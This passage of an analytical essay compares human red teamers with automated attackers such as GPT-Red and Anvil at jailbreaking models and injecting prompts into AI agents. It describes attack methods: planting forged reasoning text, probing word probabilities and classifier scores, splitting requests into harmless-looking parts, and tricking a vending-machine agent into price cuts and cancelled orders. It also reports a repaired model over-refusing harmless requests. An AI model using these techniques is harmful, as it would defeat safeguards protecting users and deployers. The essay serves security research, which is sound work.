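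Mulla and colleagues suggest that people should find promising ideas and let programs explore them. But users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Selection may also explain this gap, since the mixed group presumably includes many people who turned to a script after failing by hand. The figures therefore don't show that human involvement hurts, but they don't support the recommended combination either.

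The "automated" category here also includes far more than attacker models. Some scripts adapted to the target's replies and others tried variations of one message, but the success rates combine both kinds. In the paper's main example, a script succeeded against a database chatbot on its 614th message, long after most people would have given up. The logs are good evidence that volume and persistence help, but they provide little evidence about whether a system like PAIR or X-Teaming would beat a skilled person.

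People who solved a challenge by hand were about 5.2 times as fast, at the median, as those who used automation. One user extracted a secret string in 12 messages. Mulla and colleagues attribute this speed to creative leaps, but note that easy puzzles are quick to solve and seldom worth automating. Their examples don't fit the creative-leap explanation well, because the challenge on which people were most clearly faster (3.9 minutes against 25.8) belongs to a group they describe as systematic exploration, where they expect automation to excel.

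### People and a search program on the same tasks

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, comes closest to a direct comparison of human and automated attackers. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose the attacks that seemed best suited to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They also checked successful attacks by hand to rule out those that had only exploited flaws in the scorer.

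The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. All the challenges involved prompt injection against AI agents that handled simulated email, travel or office messages. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know whether a defence was in place.

The automated attacks came from a search program that ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in a loop as the attacker model. Twenty-nine combinations of task, model and defence appeared in both the contest and the search.

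| Attacker | Success on the 29 shared tasks |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried every task | 75% |
| Search program, one run per task | 69% |

The 100% figure combines the results of all the human participants, while the 69% figure comes from a single run of the program. Only three participants tried all 29 tasks. The program beat two of them and trailed the best participant by about two tasks. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 allowed queries, and its results varied a lot between runs, so the researchers expect that restarting it several times would help considerably. People needed fewer queries as a group but took far longer to write each one.

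The costs are just as hard to compare. The organisers spent $20,000 on prizes, most participants won nothing for their time, and the results covered more challenges than the 29 shared ones. The search needed computing instead of prize money, and its successful attacks typically took 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

The target model affected the success rate more than most of the defences did. Against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the search succeeded on 75% of a larger set of tasks. With various defences, it succeeded on 47% to 81%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate was at least 89% in every case but one.

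The program tried encodings, several languages, unusual formats and various disguises without anyone suggesting them. "At a glance", the researchers noticed no completely new strategy that was absent from the literature or the internet, which agrees with the evidence from AutoDAN-Turbo and similar systems.

### What contests add to benchmarks

A benchmark usually repeats requests and attacks that researchers chose in advance. In a contest, hundreds of people with different backgrounds look for whatever works, and some have ideas that no researcher planned for. The best performer in the early contests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, was a lawyer from Melbourne. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about these contests, Zou argues that static benchmarks create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt. He reports that 15% to 50% of the contestants' attacks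 on one model also worked on others.

Prize contests attract many attacks for relatively little money. In spring 2025, Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest to attack 22 AI agents. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft reports that nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded. The prizes totaled $171,000, or less than $3 per successful breach, although many of the breaches must have been similar.

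Prizes also influence how participants attack. In one Gray Swan contest, the ten users with the most breaks got fast-tracked job interviews at the company and the institute, which rewarded repeating an attack that worked. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* rewarded short prompts, so participants had a reason to keep resubmitting a successful attack in fewer words.

This may explain why, in that contest, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with a version of the Prompt Guard filter in place, but only 9.3% succeeded without it. Probably either different people attempted the two versions, or people who had already found a working prompt submitted it many times, since the filter can hardly have made the attack easier. A contest can show that an attack exists, but the share of submissions that succeed depends heavily on who took part and what they were trying to win.

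Organisers can't easily control how long people work, how skilled they are or which tasks they skip. They also can't be sure that people work without automated help. Gray Swan's earlier rules banned automated tools, scripts and bots for writing or submitting jailbreaks, but a participant who asks a chatbot for ideas and retypes them would be hard to catch.

Companies still pay people to find attacks, through bug bounties such as Anthropic's and contests such as the 2025 prompt injection challenge analysed by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Gray Swan relaunched its contest site, the Arena, on October 20, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the first competition on the new site offered $300,000, the company's largest prize fund so far, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The competition was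 again about prompt injection, with new scenarios each week until November 2.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to red team frontier models. In the company's first contest, in September 2024, skilled participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Models have become more robust since then, and attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot. The site's community has stayed at about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people interested. The new Arena therefore includes beginner challenges and training certificates, and invites top performers to work on paid tests for companies.

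## Company tests of automated attackers against human red teamers

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each compared an automated attacker with people who had attacked similar targets in a public contest or a bug bounty, and both reported that the automated attacker did better. The companies had stronger attacker models and far more computing power than the teams behind most of the earlier tests. They also built the attackers, ran the comparisons and stood to gain from a good result.

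### How GPT-Red tests its attacks

OpenAI's prompt injection attacker GPT-Red, which the company described in July 2026, can test an attack before submitting it. It saves a draft in a file and sends the file to a tool, which inserts the text at a fixed point in the target agent's task, such as the body of an email, and lets the agent continue. Wallace and colleagues explain that the tool then returns a record of what the agent did, feedback from judge models, and often the probabilities of the words the agent produced. GPT-Red can edit the draft and send it again, or write a program that generates variations, and only the version it finally submits counts.

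An attacker can learn much more from the probabilities than from a chat window. Suppose the chatbot guarding the password "marigold" gives the same polite refusal to two different messages. A person in a chat window would see no difference, but the probabilities might show that the chatbot was nearly certain to refuse the first message and much less certain to refuse the second, so the attacker would know which one to develop.

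GPT-Red is allowed to change only one email, search result or similar item, or a few files that have no special authority. It gets no reward for an attack that exceeds these limits.

### Self-play and mode collapse

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its targets train against each other. Each round starts with an ordinary agent task, a place to insert the attack and a goal for the attack, such as leaking private data. GPT-Red tests draft attacks and submits one. It earns a reward if the target fails, and the target earns a reward if it resists the attack and finishes its original task. Without the second condition, a target could resist attacks by ignoring all its email.

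Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, using about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. In smaller experiments with the same method, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a strategy, dropped when the target learned to resist it, and rose again when the attacker found another. The attacker began with simple attempts to override earlier instructions and later used more elaborate deceptions.

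Preliminary runs with a single target often ended in mode collapse. An attacker that finds one trick that works on the only target can earn the full reward by repeating it. With nine targets, repeating a trick that works on three earns only a third of the possible rewards, so the attacker does better by probing each target and adapting. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many targets, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack.

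In one test, an attacker was trained against nine targets that did not learn. Attacks developed on one target did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to that target. But a small difference in wording can also stop an attack from transferring, so the test doesn't show how many strategies the attacker used. Wallace and colleagues judged GPT-Red's attacks to be diverse by reading them, and did not report a diversity score.

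### GPT-Red and people on the same scenarios

The comparison with people used scenarios from the late-2025 prompt injection challenge that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attack from each scenario, had a model write a new one, and ran it against GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it, its success rate was about the human average. It did considerably better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did much better than both GPT-5.5 and the human contestants. It succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both ran the same number of tests, and it also tended to run more tests.

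GPT-5.5's result without testing is impressive because the model had neither feedback nor special training as an attacker. However, GPT-5.1 was several versions old by then. Matching the average also doesn't show that GPT-5.5 matched the best contestants, because the average includes weak attacks.

GPT-Red's lead over human red teamers is harder to interpret because it could get judges' feedback and word probabilities, which the humans probably could not. GPT-Red does not seem to have trained against GPT-5.1, but it trained extensively against closely related models, including some of GPT-5.1's successors. The human attacks also came from an earlier contest, so the humans and GPT-Red did not have the same limits on time and attempts.

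The test also fixed the goal and location of each attack, so a person who thought of a new place to hide an instruction would have got no credit for it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that GPT-Red isn't universally better than people, who may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses.

GPT-Red also succeeded in tests that had no human red teamers for comparison. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, it kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. After practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a product worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

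### A strategy that people found at the same time

One of GPT-Red's strategies is more likely to be a real discovery than most of those described earlier. It plants text written to look like the target's reasoning, so the target treats the text as its own earlier reasoning. Wallace and colleagues say the attack was new when GPT-Red found it, and that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell discovered it at around the same time.

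If neither side learned of the other's work, the attacker's strategy was new in one of the stricter senses, because no published catalogue contained it. It still resembles the long-used tactic of forging messages from someone the target trusts, except that the forged message comes from the target itself. That is a substantial step beyond rewording, but it may exploit the same weakness, which is that models have trouble telling who wrote a piece of text.

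Nearly all of this evidence concerns prompt injection, and GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks. The comparison with people included neither harmful questions nor companies' filters, so it can't show whether GPT-Red beats people at jailbreaking.

### Anvil

Anthropic built Anvil to get past those filters and published a technical report on it in November 2026. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西, describes the results in detail.

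Anvil runs several independent Claude sessions in parallel, each with its own attacker loop against the target model and its filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers. Researchers can give the sessions starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns or writing it in a foreign language. As with PAIR's streams, a session that gets stuck doesn't hold back the others.

Anthropic's previous automated attacker could go back to an earlier point in a conversation, but it lacked Anvil's tools for probing the classifiers' scores and exploring complex strategies. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyberattack tasks and the older system completed 75.

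Anvil's success also depends on the Claude model that runs it. Stronger models generally succeeded more often, which fits Panfilov and colleagues' finding that attack success rises with the attacker's ability. The attacker model's own safeguards must also be turned off. When Anthropic left them on, they blocked up to 97% of sessions, usually at the first request. An outsider with an ordinary Claude account would therefore struggle to run a copy of Anvil, and bounty participants presumably had no model that was as capable and complied as readily with requests to attack.

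### The biological weapons comparison

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly set a target of having an internal method at least as good as all its bug bounty participants together at finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The company met the target in October, almost three months early, according to *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of safety targets.

The test paired each of eight questions with each of three generations of classifiers, for 24 pairs. For each pair, Anthropic compared Anvil's result with the best human submission, a harder standard than the average submission. The submissions came from bounties that ran between April 20 and September 11. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak in 23 pairs and tied in one.

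Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. 智东西 reports that people worked on one bounty for 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. The 430 hours appear to cover only this bounty, so all 24 comparisons probably took more human work.

Anvil took one or two days and the bounty took seven weeks, so Anvil was about 25 to 50 times as fast in calendar time. Dividing 430 hours by 48 would not measure its speed fairly, because the 430 hours are the total working time over the whole bounty, while Anvil's 48 hours are elapsed time, during which many sessions could run at once.

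The result is unlikely to be due to chance. The 24 pairs aren't independent, because a jailbreak that gets past one classifier may also get past the next generation. But even if only the eight questions are treated as independent, Anvil came out ahead on all of them. If the two sides were equally good, one of them would win all eight less than 1% of the time. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests, so it didn't win simply by sending more messages.

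However, some of the wins may have been easy. Any useful answer was enough to beat people on questions where they had found nothing, and participants in the bounty described above apparently found no jailbreak for four of the eight questions.

The human red teamers may also have had a different goal. In an earlier announcement, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic asked for universal jailbreaks, which are templates that work on many questions with small changes. If the 2026 bounties paid on the same basis, participants had little reason to perfect their answers to single questions, which the 24 comparisons measured. Anthropic compared universal jailbreaks separately. Three from Anvil scored better than the two best human ones, both on average and in the worst case, but five templates are a small sample.

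Bounty participants may not show the best that people can do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that red teamers spent over 1,700 hours on one of these defences without finding an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers developed a sophisticated universal jailbreak against the company's safeguards. Specialists with closer access to the company might therefore have been stronger competition for Anvil than bounty participants were.

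### Counts from the other two tests

Anthropic also compared Anvil with outside experts on cyberattacks and on leaks of the model's reasoning, which the company keeps hidden from users.

| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks: 24 pairings of a task with a model | Tried 22, reported success on 11 | Succeeded on 24 |
| Hidden reasoning: requests before the first serious leak | About 102,200 | 435 |
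| Hidden reasoning: total requests | About 2.04 million | About 132,000 |

Anthropic rejected nine of the experts' 11 reported cyber successes because the experts had used a less protected model to write or run some of the attack code. Its rules required the protected model to carry out every step, so the human total fell to two. That rule makes sense for measuring the protected model's safeguards, but a real attacker would use a second model, so the nine rejected attacks may still pose a real danger. Anvil had 24 successes, so it would have led with or without this rule.

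In the reasoning-leak tests, Anvil produced its first serious leak after 1/235 as many requests as the human experts needed. This ratio compares a single event on each side, so luck can change it a lot. A more informative result is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks after about as many requests as the experts had needed for their first leak. The worst leaks were about equally severe on both sides, so Anvil's advantage was in speed and coverage.

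The human experts compared with Anvil probably used scripts for part of their work. 智东西 reports that they took more than 27 hours to find their first serious leak. If they sent the 102,200 requests in about the same period, they averaged roughly one per second, which is too fast to type by hand. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of the human effort involved.

### The 54 strategy clusters

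For the biological weapons test, Anthropic compared the strategies of the bounty participants and Anvil as well as their results. Its researchers sampled attack records from both. Claude then summarised the method in each record and grouped the methods into 54 clusters.

| Who used the strategy | Clusters | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil's average was higher in 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median 0.38 |
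| Anvil only | 6 | Median 0.65 |

People therefore covered 48 of the 54 clusters and Anvil covered 36. Anthropic would have missed a third of the strategies in the sample if it had relied on Anvil alone, and a ninth if it had relied on people alone. Anvil's lead on severity seems to have come mainly from using the shared strategies more effectively, since it did better on 21 of those 30.

The medians suggest that many of the human-only strategies were weak. But half of those 18 clusters scored at least 0.38, and a few could have scored higher than any of Anvil's six. A company looking for its most dangerous weakness needs to know the highest scores as well as the medians.

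Sampling also affects which clusters look exclusive to one side. A strategy that makes up 1% of the attempts has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. Some of the 18 human-only clusters may therefore appear elsewhere in Anvil's records, and some of Anvil's six may appear in the bounty records. The researchers also sampled from all attack records, including failed attempts. Part of the human lead may come from ideas that people tried and abandoned, while an attacker that quickly settles on what works would cover fewer clusters.

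Another reason for caution is that Claude both wrote Anvil's attacks and took part in the sorting, so it might describe its own methods in more or less detail than other people's. Blind sorting by human experts, as suggested for AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies, would avoid this problem.

The comparison provides little evidence about whether either side invented anything. Six clusters were missing from a sample of bounty attacks, but they may well appear in jailbreak papers or in the text Claude learned from. The 30 shared clusters don't prove that Anvil independently rediscovered human strategies either, since researchers could suggest strategies at the start. In the cyber tests, Anvil relied mostly on two familiar kinds of strategy: dividing a task into harmless-looking parts and repeatedly rewording or translating a request.

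The human attacks also came from many people, whereas every Anvil session ran on Claude. A single bounty participant would probably have covered far fewer than 48 clusters. The count is therefore a reason to keep a varied group of human testers, but it isn't evidence that an individual tester is more inventive than Anvil.

### The companies' interest in the results

Anthropic set the target for Anvil, ran the bounties, and judged Anvil's findings more substantial than the participants'. Outsiders can't easily check the severity scores, because the rules of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get permission to publish a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy is reasonable for material about biological weapons, but it means readers have to trust the company's scoring.

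These scores also lack a long-established scale. Anthropic published what it called an early draft of a framework for rating jailbreak severity when it restored access to Claude Fable 5, which it had withdrawn. Anthropic could reduce the problem by having an outside body, such as a government institute, score a sample of the results blind.

Anthropic had reasons to want Anvil to win, since the result fulfilled a public commitment and advertised Claude's abilities. But the company also revealed that its own system had obtained significant harmful information through its biological weapons classifiers within two days, which it had little reason to exaggerate. OpenAI's interest was more one-sided, because a stronger GPT-Red makes the resistance of the company's newest model look more impressive.

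### Using the attacks to strengthen defences

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues also ran a smaller controlled experiment, in which targets trained against a learning attacker became robust faster, and ended up more robust, than those trained against a fixed one. This is good evidence that self-play helps. Comparing production models would be weaker evidence, because OpenAI changed many other things between them.

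On the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. Resistance to attacks that imitate the target's reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9%. Wallace and colleagues also replayed the human attacks from the 2025 challenge. After correcting one scoring error, they found that GPT-5.6 had resisted all of them. The model did less well on especially strong attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task that they had kept out of its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

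Those last figures are probably the better guide to how well GPT-5.6 would resist a new attacker. The human attacks came from a contest held months earlier, and their writers could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt, but GPT-5.6 had trained on its attacks. A new group of people, or an attacker trained separately, would be a harder test. However, OpenAI tested the model without the additional safeguards used in its deployed products, so attacks on those products may succeed less often.

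Anthropic used Anvil to improve the classifiers that prevent leaks of hidden reasoning. Its researchers built a set of 79 sessions, each of which pairs a task with a strategy that had worked before. These sessions shortened an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions of the classifiers in the same order. 智东西 reports these changes as Anthropic updated its defences:

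| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Half of Anvil's sessions could still succeed by sending about three times as many requests as before, even though the problem looked almost solved when judged by the fixed attacks alone. The fall in real traffic is more encouraging because it involves actual users, but Anthropic made other improvements at the same time and doesn't attribute the whole change to Anvil.

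Agents can do some of the repair work too. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, which was inspired by Anvil, Skye and Eam (2026) asked an OpenAI model to restore the safety training of a small open model whose refusals someone had removed. In 12 hours, the agent reduced harmful answers on unseen questions from 470 of 663 to one. But the repaired model also refused 25 of 348 harmless requests, compared with eight for the original release, which exceeded the limit Skye and Eam had set. They used fixed questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the repaired model would resist an attacker that adapts.

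In the cyber tests, most tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages when the target had no safeguards. Current safeguards raised that to between 1,000 and 10,000 and increased the cost of an attack by up to 28 times, but Anvil still got the protected Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks. Having to send several thousand messages by hand would discourage most people, but a program can keep going as long as its operator can pay and the company doesn't block the account.
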